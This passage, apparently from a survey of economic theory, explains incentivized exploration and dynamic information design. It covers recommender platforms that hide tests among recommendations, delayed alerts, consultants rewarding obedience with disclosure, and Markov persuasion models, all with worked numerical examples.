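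The number of users who might have to explore has an upper limit that depends only on the priors. The average loss per user, compared with a planner who could give orders, therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of users. When payoffs are noisy, one trial is not enough, so the platform gives the same recommendation to whole blocks of users. The average loss then falls more slowly, at a rate of $\ln T / T^{1/3}$.

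The platform benefits when users don't know their place in line. A user who thinks she is equally likely to be anywhere in line expects the average payoff, which is what the platform maximizes, so their interests no longer conflict. If drivers know only whether they are traveling before, during or after rush hour, the first driver in each period does all the exploring for that period. But drivers then have a reason to find out their exact place.

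### Over-recommending gradually

In the two-option example, the platform learns A's payoff as soon as the first user tries it. Feedback on a new film or song comes in more slowly, and Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, work out what the platform should do in that case. In their model, a film is worth 1 to every viewer if it is good and 0 if it is bad. Watching it takes time or money worth $c$. The shared prior probability $p_0$ that it is good is below $c$, so nobody would watch it without a recommendation.

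If the film is good, proof of this arrives at a random time, and it tends to arrive sooner if more people watch. A bad film never produces any news, so the longer the platform hears nothing, the lower its own probability $p_t$ that the film is good. Once it has good news, it recommends the film to everyone. Until then, it recommends the film to a randomly chosen fraction of users, which Che and Hörner call spam. The largest fraction that users will tolerate is

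$$\hat\alpha(p_t) = \frac{(1-c)(p_0-p_t)}{(1-p_0)(c-p_t)}.$$

On the day of release $p_t$ equals $p_0$ and the fraction is zero, because users know that no news can have arrived yet. As time passes, good news becomes a more plausible reason for a recommendation, and the platform can mix in more spam. It stops exploring when $p_t$ falls so low that further exploration no longer justifies the loss to viewers.

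With the values Che and Hörner use for one of their graphs, including $c = 2/3$ and $p_0 = 1/2$, the fraction climbs from zero to 31% and then drops to zero when $p_t$ reaches 0.35. A platform that could give orders would send everyone to the film until $p_t$ fell to the same level, which would take about a third as long.

The process needs some source of information other than persuaded users. Without one, good news could never arrive, and the tolerable fraction would stay at zero. The platform can do its own research, as the music service Pandora does when it has musicologists classify songs by about 450 attributes, or it can rely on fans who would watch anyway. Besides providing information, such research makes recommendations more believable.

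Public ratings work less well than private recommendations. If everyone can see when a campaign starts, and the platform always starts it on the same day regardless of news, users will recognize it as spam. The platform therefore has to randomize the start time, and Che and Hörner prove that users then learn more slowly on average and are worse off.

### Hiding one test among many good recommendations

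Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, allow for noisy payoffs and any fixed number of options. With two options, their basic procedure has three steps:

1. Recommend A to an initial group of users and work out from their results which option now looks better.
2. Divide the following users into groups of $L$. In each group, pick one person at random and recommend B to her.
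3. Recommend the better-looking option to everyone else in the group.

A user who hears "B" may be the test case, but B may also be the better-looking option. She obeys if the groups are large enough. Let $Y$ be B's expected lead over A once the platform has seen the initial results. Apart from a minimum size for the initial group, the condition is

$$L \;\ge\; 1 + \frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\mathbb{E}[Y;\,Y>0]}.$$

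In the two-option example, B leads by 0.3 with probability one half, so the condition is $L \ge 1 + 0.1/0.15 \approx 1.67$. This bound equals $1/0.6$, so it restates the earlier limit on $q$.

Mansour and colleagues use this procedure as the first stage of an algorithm that drops poor options as evidence against them comes in. Its regret against always choosing the best option grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$ at worst, and only like $\log T$ when the best option has a clear lead. Even a platform whose users always follow recommendations could not improve on these rates, apart from a logarithmic factor in the first and a fixed amount of regret at the start. The block method of Kremer and colleagues has a regret of about $T^{2/3}$. For a million users, ignoring constants, the block method's regret is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the algorithm of Mansour and colleagues. Their algorithm also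 needs less knowledge of the prior and allows users' priors to differ somewhat.

They also show how to turn any bandit algorithm into one whose recommendations users will follow. The platform first collects some data on every option. Then, in each group of users, the algorithm chooses for one user picked at random, while the rest are recommended the option that looks best. Users can't tell which kind of recommendation they received. This slows learning by a constant factor, but the constant depends on the prior and in some cases grows exponentially with the number of options. The method also works if the platform adapts its advice to users' visible characteristics, learns from the text of reviews, or has aims of its own, such as limiting the cost of treatments that patients get for free.

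### What strong beliefs cost

Suppose A's reward is 0 with probability 1% and 0.8 otherwise. Users are nearly sure that A is better, and the formula gives $L = 165$, so the platform can use only one user in 165 to test B. *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (Sellke and Slivkins, 2020) studies how much this limit must slow testing when the options' prior distributions are independent.

Sellke and Slivkins study Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm from 1933. In each round, it draws one plausible set of payoffs from its current posterior distribution and recommends the best option in that set, so it recommends each option with the posterior probability that the option is best. They prove that users will follow the unmodified algorithm's recommendations once the platform has enough initial data on every option. If all options have the same prior mean, users will follow them from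 the start.

Users' incentives therefore add to regret only while the platform collects the initial data, instead of increasing it by a constant factor forever. After that, regret grows like $\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ options, the best possible rate. In typical cases, the number of users needed for the initial stage grows only polynomially with the number of options but exponentially with the strength of users' beliefs, measured by how narrow their priors are. For some common priors, the data needed on each option grow only with the logarithm of $K$. Sellke and Slivkins suggest that restaurants could pay an entry fee to be listed, which would cover these first trials.

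### Options nobody will try

If A's lower payoff were 0.35 instead of 0, no recommendation policy could get anyone to try B. The second user knows that the first took A, and even A's worst payoff beats B's average of 0.3. She therefore refuses B, and so does each later user, knowing that everyone before took A. Yet B would have a higher payoff than A 30% of the time. Sellke and Slivkins prove that, under mild conditions, a platform can get users to try an option only if every alternative has some chance of being worse than that option's prior mean.

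Mansour and colleagues describe a similar problem when payoffs are correlated. If A's results contain no information about the difference between A and B, no number of trials of A will persuade anyone to switch to B.

### Users who differ or know more than the platform

A platform can handle differences among users if it can see them. In Che and Hörner's model, a platform whose belief in a film has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4 can spam 40% of the users whose cost of watching is 0.6, but only 10% of those whose cost is 0.8. If costs are private and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the platform can do no better than full transparency.

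Users may also disagree about how good the options are likely to be. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) shows that the platform doesn't need to know users' beliefs if they are unsure of their place in line. The argument uses swap regret, which measures how much better users who got the same recommendation would have done if they had all switched to another option. Low swap regret means that the obedience constraint nearly holds on average across the line. A user who doesn't know her place in line can only reason about that average, so she has little to gain by disobeying.

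A user's uncertainty about her place in line can be small compared with the length of the line. Roughly speaking, a user who knows she is the 113,000th customer, give or take 500, is uncertain enough. She must also think that every option has a real chance of being the best and that payoffs change only slowly.

Outside information about past results is harder to deal with. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) gives an example in which option 1 pays a fixed amount, equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and option 2 pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. Each user has a 50% chance of seeing the whole record of past results, and the platform can't tell who has seen it. If the record shows that option 1 pays more than 0.4, informed users will refuse to test option 2, so no recommendation to test it will be acceptable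 to everyone. But the platform can let informed users refuse and keep asking until an uninformed user agrees.

If every user sees the record, nobody tests option 2 after option 1 has paid more than 0.4, whatever the platform tells them. Averaged over all possible payoffs of option 1, each later user then loses

$$0.4\int_{0.4}^{1}(1-r)\,dr = 0.072$$

compared with a user who gets the better option, and this loss never shrinks.

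Chakarov and colleagues also drop the assumption that users have a single prior. They assume only that a user avoids dominated options. An option is dominated if another is at least as good in every scenario she considers possible and better in at least one. In one of their examples, either option 1 gives a reward of 0.5 and option 2 gives nothing, or the reverse. Option 3 gives 0.25 or 0.55 with equal probability.

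Suppose the first user tries option 3 and gets 0.25. Everyone knows that one of the other options gives 0.5, but not which one, so the next user can reasonably choose option 3 again. If every later user does the same, each gets 0.25 less than they could have. If just one user followed a recommendation to try option 1, everyone would learn which option gives 0.5.

### When the same person comes back

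Someone who consults an AI every week is every user in the sequence. She chose A and remembers that its reward was 0.8. If the AI then recommends B, she knows that it is a test, and she refuses if she is myopic. The probability of 0.6 in the two-option example depended on the second user not knowing A's reward. Her situation is instead like the example by Chakarov and colleagues in which everyone sees the record.

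If she looks ahead, however, she has her own reason to explore. Testing B lowers her payoff by 0.5 now and raises it by 0.06 in every later round, so she will try it if at least nine more rounds remain. If the rounds go on forever, she will try it if her discount factor is above about 0.89. Ramalingam and colleagues note that models with a single long-lived receiver don't have the conflict between a patient platform and myopic users. An impatient decision-maker still explores too little, and the platform can no longer hide her own results from her.

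An AI can still have information she lacks, such as other people's results. Suppose A paid her 0.8 and that, if B pays 1, there is a 50% chance that the AI already knows this from other users. It recommends B whenever it knows that B pays 1, and otherwise with probability $q$. With probability 0.15 the AI knows, and she gains 0.2 by obeying. In the remaining 85% of cases B is worth only $0.15/0.85 \approx 0.18$ to her, and she loses 0.62. She obeys only if

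$$0.15 \times 0.2 \;\ge\; 0.85 \times 0.62\,q,$$

which gives a limit of about 0.06, a tenth of the earlier one. Once she has tried B, she knows both payoffs and the AI has nothing left to hide about these two options.

A hospital, like this decision-maker, sees how its own patients do, so an AI can't easily get it to explore by concealing outcomes. But many patients come only once and don't see other patients' results, so the hospital could get them to explore by concealing those results.

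### Whether it is fair to the early users

TSE's *Do you trust recommendations?* (2018), an interview with Hörner by the Toulouse School of Economics, presents such systems as better for users collectively, even though they put more strain on some. In the two-option example, the second user bears most of the strain. There is a 21% chance that A yielded 0.8, the platform sends her to B anyway, and she gets nothing from B.

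Mansour and colleagues regard obedience as a guarantee of fairness because no user expects to do worse by following the recommendation than by relying on her prior. The second user expects 0.40 either way. But she would expect 0.55 with an open record, so the guarantee looks much weaker if you think she has a right to see what the platform knows.

The guarantee also depends on users knowing the rule. If they trust the platform without knowing it, the platform can send the second user to B every time. Her expected payoff is then only 0.3, less than if the platform didn't exist. Kremer and colleagues report that the president of the navigation app Waze admitted that the app sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about that route. A driver who doesn't know how often this happens can't tell whether following the app is worthwhile. Publishing the rule would let drivers judge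 that without revealing the record. Users who didn't yet know their place in line might well agree to the rule, since with enough users it raises the average payoff.

The platform could also pay for the test openly, by telling the second user that A yielded 0.8 and offering her 0.5 to try B. This fully covers her expected loss. If nine or more users are still to come, their gains exceed the payment, so in principle the platform can afford an open test whenever a hidden one would be worthwhile. Hiding the record is cheaper, because a user who doesn't know A's result needs only 0.1 to try B, the difference between the two prior means.

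Che and Hörner point out that a platform can't easily check whether someone it paid to watch a film watched attentively. Mansour and colleagues add that payments can bias the sample, for example by attracting poorer patients to a medical trial, and that money doesn't fully make up for a bad medical outcome.

Medical trials already conceal interim results. According to Mansour and colleagues, the rules on informed consent don't appear to require researchers to reveal these results, and leaks can bias patients and doctors toward whichever treatment is ahead. But trial participants have agreed to take part in an experiment, while a hospital that hid experiments among its ordinary recommendations would be running them without its patients' consent.

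## Timing disclosure to a receiver who looks ahead

Concealing past results works best on people who come only once. With a receiver who stays, the designer can also choose when to reveal what it knows, and a receiver who looks ahead may do what the designer wants now in order to learn more later. In models of this problem, the designer is also the adviser. It knows the state, commits to a disclosure policy and sends messages over time, while the receiver acts repeatedly. The state either stays fixed or changes by itself.

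### Delaying an alert

The standard example comes from *Beeps* (Ely, 2017). An office worker wants to check her email, and her employer wants her to keep working. Suppose the inbox starts empty and messages arrive at random at an average rate of 0.1 a minute. She works as long as the probability of a waiting message is at most one half, then stops to check. The employer is the designer and controls only the alert on her computer.

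Without an alert, the probability that at least one message has arrived within $t$ minutes is $1-e^{-0.1t}$. This reaches one half at $t = \ln 2/0.1 \approx 6.9$, so she works for 6.9 minutes. With an immediate alert, she knows that if the computer is silent, no message is waiting, so she works until the first one arrives, which takes 10 minutes on average.

Now suppose the alert sounds 6.9 minutes after the first message arrives. During the first 6.9 minutes she learns nothing, and her probability climbs to one half as before. After that, she can infer from the silence that no message had arrived by 6.9 minutes ago. Any waiting message must have come since then, and the probability of that is

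$$1 - e^{-0.1 \times 6.93} = \tfrac12.$$

Her probability that a message has arrived therefore stays at one half until the alert sounds, and she keeps working. The first message takes 10 minutes on average and the alert follows 6.9 minutes later, so she works for 16.9 minutes on average. With a longer delay, her probability would pass one half before any alert could sound, and she would stop after 6.9 minutes.

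The employer could also make the alert random instead of delaying it. If each message triggers an immediate alert with probability 0.8, Ely's formula implies that the employee works for 11.7 minutes on average, which is close to the best that random alerts can achieve.

| Alert | Average working time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.9 |
| Immediate | 10.0 |
| Immediate, for a random 80% of messages | 11.7 |
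| Delayed by 6.9 minutes | 16.9 |

No other policy beats the delayed alert. Ely proves this with a version of the concave envelope that looks ahead. If $f(\mu)$ is the belief that $\mu$ turns into by the next period without news, the designer's highest payoff $V$ satisfies

$$V = \text{concave envelope of } \bigl[(1-\delta)\,\hat v + \delta\,(V \circ f)\bigr].$$

In this example there is also a shortcut. The probability that no message has arrived by minute $t$ is $e^{-0.1t}$. Whenever she is working, there must be at least an even chance that the inbox is empty, so the probability that she is still working at minute $t$ cannot exceed $2e^{-0.1t}$. Her average working time is therefore at most

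$$\int_0^{6.93} 1\,dt + \int_{6.93}^{\infty} 2e^{-0.1t}\,dt = 6.93 + 10.$$

The delayed alert reaches this limit at every moment, so it is the best policy however patient the employer is.

The policy requires commitment because once a message has been waiting for 6.9 minutes, the employer would rather not sound the alert at all. A worker who expected the employer to withhold it would learn nothing from the silence and would stop after 6.9 minutes. Commitment is therefore worth 10 minutes to the employer.

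### Disclosing only what the present round requires

The employer reveals nothing while the worker would work anyway, and then just enough to keep her working. Renault, Solan and Vieille call this a greedy policy and ask when it is optimal in *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision* (2014). In their model, an adviser earns a fee each time an investor invests, and the investor invests whenever the expected payoff in the current round is not negative. The state changes at random between rounds. If the investor would invest without news, a greedy adviser says nothing. Otherwise, the adviser reveals only what is needed to make investment as likely as possible in that round.

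Renault and colleagues prove that with two states, the adviser's best policy is the greedy one, which maximizes the current period's payoff. This holds even when the state tends to persist, so that telling the investor something today leaves the adviser with less of an advantage tomorrow.

To see why, suppose that the investor needs at least an even chance that the market is good, and that the prior is 0.3, as in the prosecutor's case. Each month the market stays as it is with probability 0.8. Otherwise a new draw makes it good with probability 0.3. In the first month, the adviser copies the prosecutor, so the investor invests with probability 0.6 and holds a belief of 0.5, or declines and holds a belief of 0. By the next month these beliefs have drifted to 0.46 and 0.06. The adviser can then get investment with probability 0.92 in the first case and 0.12 in the second, and the average is

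$$0.6 \times 0.92 + 0.4 \times 0.12 = 0.6.$$

An adviser who had revealed nothing in the first month could get at most 0.6 in the second, so disclosing early did not leave the adviser worse off.

With three states, it can lead to a large loss. The following numbers fit a counterexample by Renault and colleagues. Investing gains 99 in a boom, loses 99 in a crash and loses 1 in a slump. The investor starts with a 2% probability of a boom and 98% of a crash. In every later round, a boom or a crash turns into a slump with probability one half, and a slump lasts forever.

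In the first round, the adviser can offset each unit of boom probability against only one unit of crash probability. Under the greedy policy, which does this, the investor invests with probability 0.04. In the other 96% of cases the investor learns that there is a crash and never invests again, so the probability of investment is at most 0.04 in every later round. An adviser who stays silent for one round does better. By the second round, half the probability has moved to the slump, where investing loses only 1, and each unit of boom probability can offset 99 units of slump. The investor then invests with probability 0.505. With a discount factor of 0.9, that round alone is worth 0.45 of a fee, discounted to the first round, compared with at most 0.40 for all rounds of the greedy policy.

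This example depends on an unusual starting point. Renault and colleagues consider the case where the state stays the same until a random shock redraws it from a fixed distribution. They prove that the greedy policy is optimal for any number of states when the investor's prior equals that distribution. From any other prior, some optimal policy eventually becomes greedy.

Their investor considers only the current round, so the model also covers a new investor arriving each round. An early version of Ely's paper found that the delayed alert remains optimal even for a far-sighted worker. Ball (2023) points out in *Dynamic Information Provision* that this result is special to problems with only two actions.

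Suppose the state is fixed and a receiver can choose only the designer's favorite action or one alternative. She can always ignore every message and take the alternative in each round. Compared with that plan, obeying changes only the rounds in which the designer recommends its favorite, so obeying is worthwhile only if the favorite is, on average, the better choice in those rounds. A promise of later information can't make her accept a loss, because the information could only tell her when to take an action she could have taken all along.

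### Paying for obedience with information

When the receiver has a third action available, a designer can get her to do something that is never in her immediate interest. *Contracting over persistent information* (Zhao, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal who knows which of two fixed states is true and wants an agent to choose one particular action as often as possible. The principal cannot pay the agent, end the relationship or restrict the agent's choices. One example is an external consultant (the designer) with a clear agenda for a company (the receiver).

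Their main numerical example fits this story. Demand is high with probability 1/3 and normal otherwise, and only the consultant knows which. The company chooses a plan in every round, with these payoffs:

| Company's payoff per round | Normal demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1 | 0 |
| Plan B | 0 | 2 |
| Consultant's plan | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The consultant earns 1 whenever the company uses her plan. Without information, the company can earn 2/3 from either of the other two plans. One of these two is better for the company than the consultant's plan whatever it believes about demand, so she can't earn anything through persuasion in a single round.

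She can still offer a trade in which the company uses her plan now and learns something about demand in the next round. If it refuses, she never tells it anything. Let $p$ be the company's probability of high demand, $u(a,p)$ its payoff this round from the recommended action $a$, and $w$ the average payoff per round that she promises it from the next round on. Let $m(p)$ be the most it could earn per round without further information. The company obeys if

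$$(1-\delta)\,u(a,p) + \delta w \;\ge\; m(p).$$

Zhao and colleagues set the discount factor at 1/2. In the first round the condition is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 w \ge \tfrac23$, so the promise's value per round, $w$, must be at least 5/6. Full knowledge of demand is worth 4/3, so the consultant doesn't have to reveal everything at once.

A simple policy is to reveal demand after the company has used her plan for a set number of rounds. The company will accept two rounds but not three. Two rounds leave it with an average of 0.71, which is more than the 0.67 it could get alone, so she gives it more than she needs to. If she instead reveals demand with probability 1/4 after each round in which it follows her plan, the company is exactly indifferent between following the plan and acting alone, and she earns more.

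The best policy also accounts for the company losing more from her plan when demand is high. A company that knew demand was high would give up 1.5 per round by using her plan, compared with 0.5 if it knew demand was normal. She should therefore disclose high demand first, so that the company can stop using her plan when it loses more from it. She reveals nothing in the first round. In the second round, if demand is high, she says so with probability 1/4. If she says nothing, the probability the company assigns to high demand falls to 27%, which lowers its expected loss from using her plan. In the third round she does the same with probability 5/12, and continued silence lowers the company's probability to 18%. In the fourth round she reveals the truth in 88% of the remaining cases. In the rest, the company uses her plan once more and learns the truth in the fifth round.

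| Policy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Consultant's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal everything after two rounds | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.750 |
| Reveal everything with probability 1/4 per round | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.800 |
| Best policy | 1 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.837 |

The middle columns give the probability that the company uses her plan, and the last gives her average payoff per round, with discounting.

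The last two payoffs follow from a budget. Knowing demand in every round would raise the company's payoff by $\tfrac43 - \tfrac23 = \tfrac23$, and this is all the consultant has to pay with. Let $\bar p$ be the average probability of high demand in the rounds when the company uses her plan. In such a round, it gives up $(1+\bar p) - \tfrac12$ compared with a company that knows demand. If she leaves it no surplus, the discounted share of rounds she can buy is

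$$\frac{2/3}{1/2 + \bar p}.$$

Random disclosure leaves $\bar p$ at 1/3, which gives 0.8. The best policy lowers it to 0.297, which gives 0.837. (Zhao and colleagues print 0.197 for this average, but their own beliefs and payoffs imply 0.297.)

In general, the principal keeps recommending its favorite action and rewarding the agent with information in the next round until the agent either learns the state or holds a belief that makes the favorite action its own best choice. In the second case, the principal has no reason to reveal anything more. Once an optimal policy recommends a different action, it never returns to the favorite. If it did, the principal could disclose the later information sooner and get the favorite action sooner too.

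Promising to disclose the state in the next round does not persuade an agent that is already too sure of it. If the company put the probability of high demand at only 10%, it could earn 0.9 with plan A, but only 0.8 by following the consultant's plan and then getting full disclosure. The consultant would first have to make the company less certain, which she could do by revealing normal demand in 40% of all cases. In the remaining 60%, the probability of high demand would rise to 1/6, at which the company is just willing to use her plan once in return for the truth.

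### Telling someone once it is too late to quit

A similar first step appears in *Moving the Goalposts* (Ely and Szydlowski, 2020), where the principal knows how long a task will take and the agent does not. The principal's first disclosure makes the agent optimistic enough to start. If the task is difficult, the agent learns this only after working long enough to be close to finishing.

Suppose the reward is worth four weeks of effort, and the task takes two weeks if it is easy and five if it is difficult. An agent who knew the task was difficult would never begin. But if she finds out after two weeks, only three remain, and she will finish. A far-sighted agent foresees this, so she starts only if her probability $q$ that the task is easy satisfies

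$$2q - (1-q) \ge 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q \ge \tfrac13.$$

Suppose the prior probability of an easy task is 0.2. If the task is difficult, the principal has to say so at the outset half of the time. When the principal doesn't say the task is difficult, the agent's probability that it is easy rises to 1/3, and the agent starts.

The receiver has only two choices here, to work or to quit, yet withholding information changes what she does. The argument about two actions doesn't apply because the work she has already done makes finishing more attractive. In the consulting example, every round offers the same choice, and the consultant has to keep paying.

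Whether to disclose information all at once or gradually depends on the task, but it can also depend on the sender's risk aversion and ability to commit. Chen and Liu (2026) find that the choice can depend on the principal's absolute risk aversion, which here measures how much the principal dislikes uncertainty about when the agent will stop. In Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020), *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, a sender wants a receiver to delay an irreversible decision. If the sender can commit to future disclosures, it does best by revealing everything at once after a delay. If it can commit only within each period and strongly prefers a later decision, it reveals information gradually, because the receiver has no reason to trust a promise to reveal everything later.

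### A fixed fact runs out, but a changing one does not

Unlike a wage, which can be paid repeatedly, a fact can be revealed to the same receiver only once. After the company has learned what demand is, the consultant has nothing left to offer, and the company never uses her plan again.

Ball shows that a changing state renews the designer's influence over the receiver. Suppose a head office knows the demand in a branch's market in each of two months. The branch wants its stock to match demand, while the head office wants six units more than that. Each one's loss is the square of the gap between the actual stock and the stock it wants. In Ball's notation, demand in the second month is a share $\rho$ of the first month's demand plus a random change with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of first-month demand, given what the head office has told the branch, is $v$.

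In the second month, the head office reveals demand if the branch followed its earlier recommendation, and says nothing if it didn't. Ordering $b$ units too many costs the branch $b^2$. Going uninformed in the second month costs it the variance of demand, so it obeys if

$$b^2 \le \delta\,(\rho^2 v + \sigma^2).$$

With $\delta = \rho = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 4$, the head office can tell the branch everything about the first month and still get it to order two extra units, because next month's demand will be partly new. If demand never changed, a head office that disclosed everything in the first month could not get any extra units.

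The head office can do better by withholding some information. If it leaves the branch with a variance of 5, the branch orders three extra units. The head office then loses $(6-3)^2 + 5 = 14$ in the first month, compared with $(6-2)^2 = 16$ under full disclosure. In the second month the branch matches demand under either policy.

When the relationship has no end date and the designer wants a large enough distortion, Ball finds that the best policy is to report the state with a delay that shrinks to zero. Once the delay reaches zero, the designer keeps the receiver fully informed, and the receiver keeps distorting its actions by a constant amount to avoid losing the reports. In this case, the designer can respond to a deviation by withholding information for one period and then resuming, and doesn't need to threaten permanent silence. If the state does not change randomly, the distortion instead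 fades exponentially toward zero.

The same distinction would matter if a decision-maker rewarded an AI with access to data that it valued. An archive would stop working as a reward once the AI had a copy. The decision-maker could keep rewarding good conduct with access to new records, as long as the AI could not fully predict them from the old ones.

### If the receiver can see her own results

The consultant's and the head office's policies work only because the receiver can't learn from her own payoffs. The company can't observe whether plan A earned 1 or 0 when it runs it. Ball explicitly makes the same assumption, since the branch could otherwise work out demand from its losses. He adds that the forces in the model should still apply as long as the designer knows something the receiver doesn't.

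In the consulting example, that advantage disappears if the company sees its earnings. It can try plan A once, which earns 2/3 on average, as much as any choice it could make without information, and reveals demand. From the second round on, it earns 4/3. The consultant can offer at most 1/2 in the first round and 4/3 afterwards, so the company refuses at any discount factor and never adopts her plan. In the repeated loop, the decision-maker normally sees outcomes too, so promised information could keep her following an adviser only where outcomes come late, are too noisy to interpret, or don't reveal the fact she needs. None of these designers faces a far-sighted receiver whose actions change the state itself.

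The designers also have nothing to learn. The employer sets the delay at 6.9 minutes because it knows the arrival rate and knows that the worker stops once the probability passes one half. Suppose she actually stops once it passes 0.4. She then leaves after $-\ln(0.6)/0.1 \approx 5.1$ minutes, before the alert can sound, whereas a delay of 5.1 minutes would have kept her working for 15.1 minutes on average. An immediate alert keeps her working for 10 minutes on average whatever her threshold, so an employer who is unsure of the threshold may do better with an immediate alert. The employer could also try different delays and watch when she stops. The designer in *Learning to Design Information* (2026) similarly has to learn, and its benchmark policy punishes disobedience by withholding information.

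## When following advice changes the next situation

The employee's inbox fills up whether or not she checks it, and the company's actions don't change the demand the consultant knows about. But following advice often changes what happens next. A driver who accepts a platform's suggestion to go to the airport is then at the airport, and a patient who takes a recommended drug may need a different one next month. Computer scientists study such cases with Markov persuasion processes. In these models, one party, usually a platform or an app, is both designer and adviser, and the receiver acts.

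### One round and the next

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Information Design*, introduced the model with online platforms in mind. The situation is whatever everyone can see and carries over between rounds, such as how many drivers are in each district. The state, as before, is the hidden fact on which payoffs depend, such as where the next passengers will be. (The papers often call the situation the state, and the hidden fact an outcome or a parameter.) Each round has five steps:

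1. Everyone sees the situation $s$.
2. Chance selects the state $\omega$ with probability $\mu(\omega \mid s)$, and only the designer sees it.
3. The designer recommends action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s,\omega)$, following a scheme it has announced.
4. The receiver acts and earns $u(s,\omega,a)$, while the designer earns $v(s,\omega,a)$.
5. The next situation is $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,\omega,a)$.

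If each receiver is myopic, the designer's highest total payoff from situation $s$ onwards satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \sum_{\omega,a} \mu(\omega \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid s,\omega)\Bigl[v(s,\omega,a) + \delta \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\omega,a)\,V(s')\Bigr],$$

where $\pi$ must meet the one-round obedience constraint in every situation, with $\mu(\omega \mid s)$ as the prior and $u(s,\omega,a)$ as the receiver's payoff. The constraint has no term for later rounds, because a myopic receiver ignores them. Only the designer's payoff has changed, since it now includes the value of the next situation.

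### The boat that needs repairs

Suppose a boat-hire agency gets a reliable weather forecast every morning and its customers don't. The weather is good on 30% of days. Each day a new customer decides whether to sail, which earns her 1 in good weather and loses her 1 in bad. The agency earns 1 per rental. Sailing in bad weather damages the boat, and each day it spends in repair, it has a 10% chance of being ready the next morning.

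If the future didn't matter, the agency would face the same problem as the prosecutor. It would recommend sailing on every good day and on 3/7 of the bad ones, so it would rent out an available boat 60% of the time.

Suppose the agency discounts the future by $\delta = 0.9$ per day. If it always tells the truth, an available boat is worth $0.3/(1-0.9) = 3$, and a boat in repair is worth $R = 0.9\,(0.1 \times 3 + 0.9R)$, or about 1.42. Renting out the boat in bad weather brings in 1 today but reduces the agency's discounted future earnings by $0.9 \times (3 - 1.42) \approx 1.42$, so it should tell the truth. With the prosecutor's scheme, an available boat would be worth only 2.48.

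The agency does better by telling the truth whenever $\delta$ exceeds 5/6. Its customers then gain 0.3 on average each day the boat is available, instead of nothing, although none of them cares about the boat. But they benefit only because the agency bears the loss from the damage. If bad-weather trips left the agency better off the next day, it would mislead customers as often as the obedience constraint allowed.

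In *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making*, Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) prove that when receivers are myopic, an algorithm can find the best scheme in polynomial time, even if the process never ends, and the designer gains nothing by remembering earlier rounds. In their simulations with random payoffs, the designer did nearly as well as if it had chosen the actions itself, unless its interests and the receiver's were opposed.

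### A receiver who comes back for more advice

A far-sighted receiver also considers where an action leads and what advice will be available there. In an example by Gan and colleagues, a designer wants a user to go from place 0 through place 1 to place 2. Two actions lead from place 0 to place 1. One will earn the user 1 and the other will lose him 1, but only the designer knows which is which. Without advice, he stays where he is and the designer gets nothing.

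If the designer reveals the better action, a myopic user goes all the way to place 2, and the designer earns 6. A far-sighted user turns back at place 1 to benefit from the advice at place 0 again. He keeps going back and forth, and the designer earns only 4/3.

The designer can make turning back less attractive by making its advice at place 0 less informative. If it names the better action 10% of the time and otherwise picks one of the two at random, the user goes on to place 2 and the designer earns 5.55. The designer does even better, earning 6 again, if it gives full advice but threatens to stop advising for good if the user ever disobeys.

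Such threats are easy to design. The designer works out its best scheme for someone who looks ahead but expects no further advice, and then adds the threat. Gan and colleagues prove that a far-sighted receiver will obey. But this scheme isn't always the best one, and finding the best is much harder. If the scheme may depend only on the current situation, and $\lambda$ is the number of situations in which something is hidden, then no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much more than $1/\lambda$ of the highest possible payoff unless P = NP. With 100 such situations, that is about 1%. The problem remains hard when the scheme can depend on a fixed number of recent rounds.

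### Why the designer needs a memory

*Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) shows that looking only for schemes without memory was a mistake. It illustrates this with drivers who may have to travel to an airport without a passenger. The following numbers fit that story.

The next good fare at the airport is equally likely to be at Terminal 1 or Terminal 2, and only the platform knows which. A driver earns 6 at the right terminal and nothing at the other. The platform earns 10 whenever a driver goes to Terminal 1. Half of the drivers arrive with a passenger, and the other half would have to drive there empty, at a cost of 4.

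A driver without information expects to earn 3 at the airport, so nobody drives there empty. Suppose the platform recommends Terminal 2 a third of the time when the fare is there, and recommends Terminal 1 in all other cases. A driver then expects to earn 4, just enough to make the empty trip worthwhile.

| Who gets this information | Platform earns per driver with a passenger | Platform earns per driver without one | Average |
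|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 | 5.00 |
| All drivers | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.33 |
| Only drivers who came empty | 10 | 8.33 | 9.17 |

All drivers are in the same situation once they reach the airport, so a scheme without memory has to treat them alike. The platform earns most if it remembers which drivers arrived without a passenger. In Bernasconi and colleagues' example, the designer earns 25 without memory and 30 with it.

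Remembering everything is impractical. With ten situations and three actions, there are about $10^{29}$ possible histories by the twentieth round. But the platform doesn't need the driver's whole history, only the 4 that it promised him. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that, in general, the designer loses nothing by keeping track of just the current situation and a promise $w$, the least that the receiver can expect from now on. Let $w'$ be the promise for the next round, and $\hat V(s')$ what the receiver could earn from situation $s'$ onwards without advice. The scheme must satisfy

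$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(s,\omega,a) + w'\bigr] \ge w \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(s,\omega,a) + w' \mid a\bigr] \ge \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(s,\omega,a') + \hat V(s') \mid a\bigr].$$

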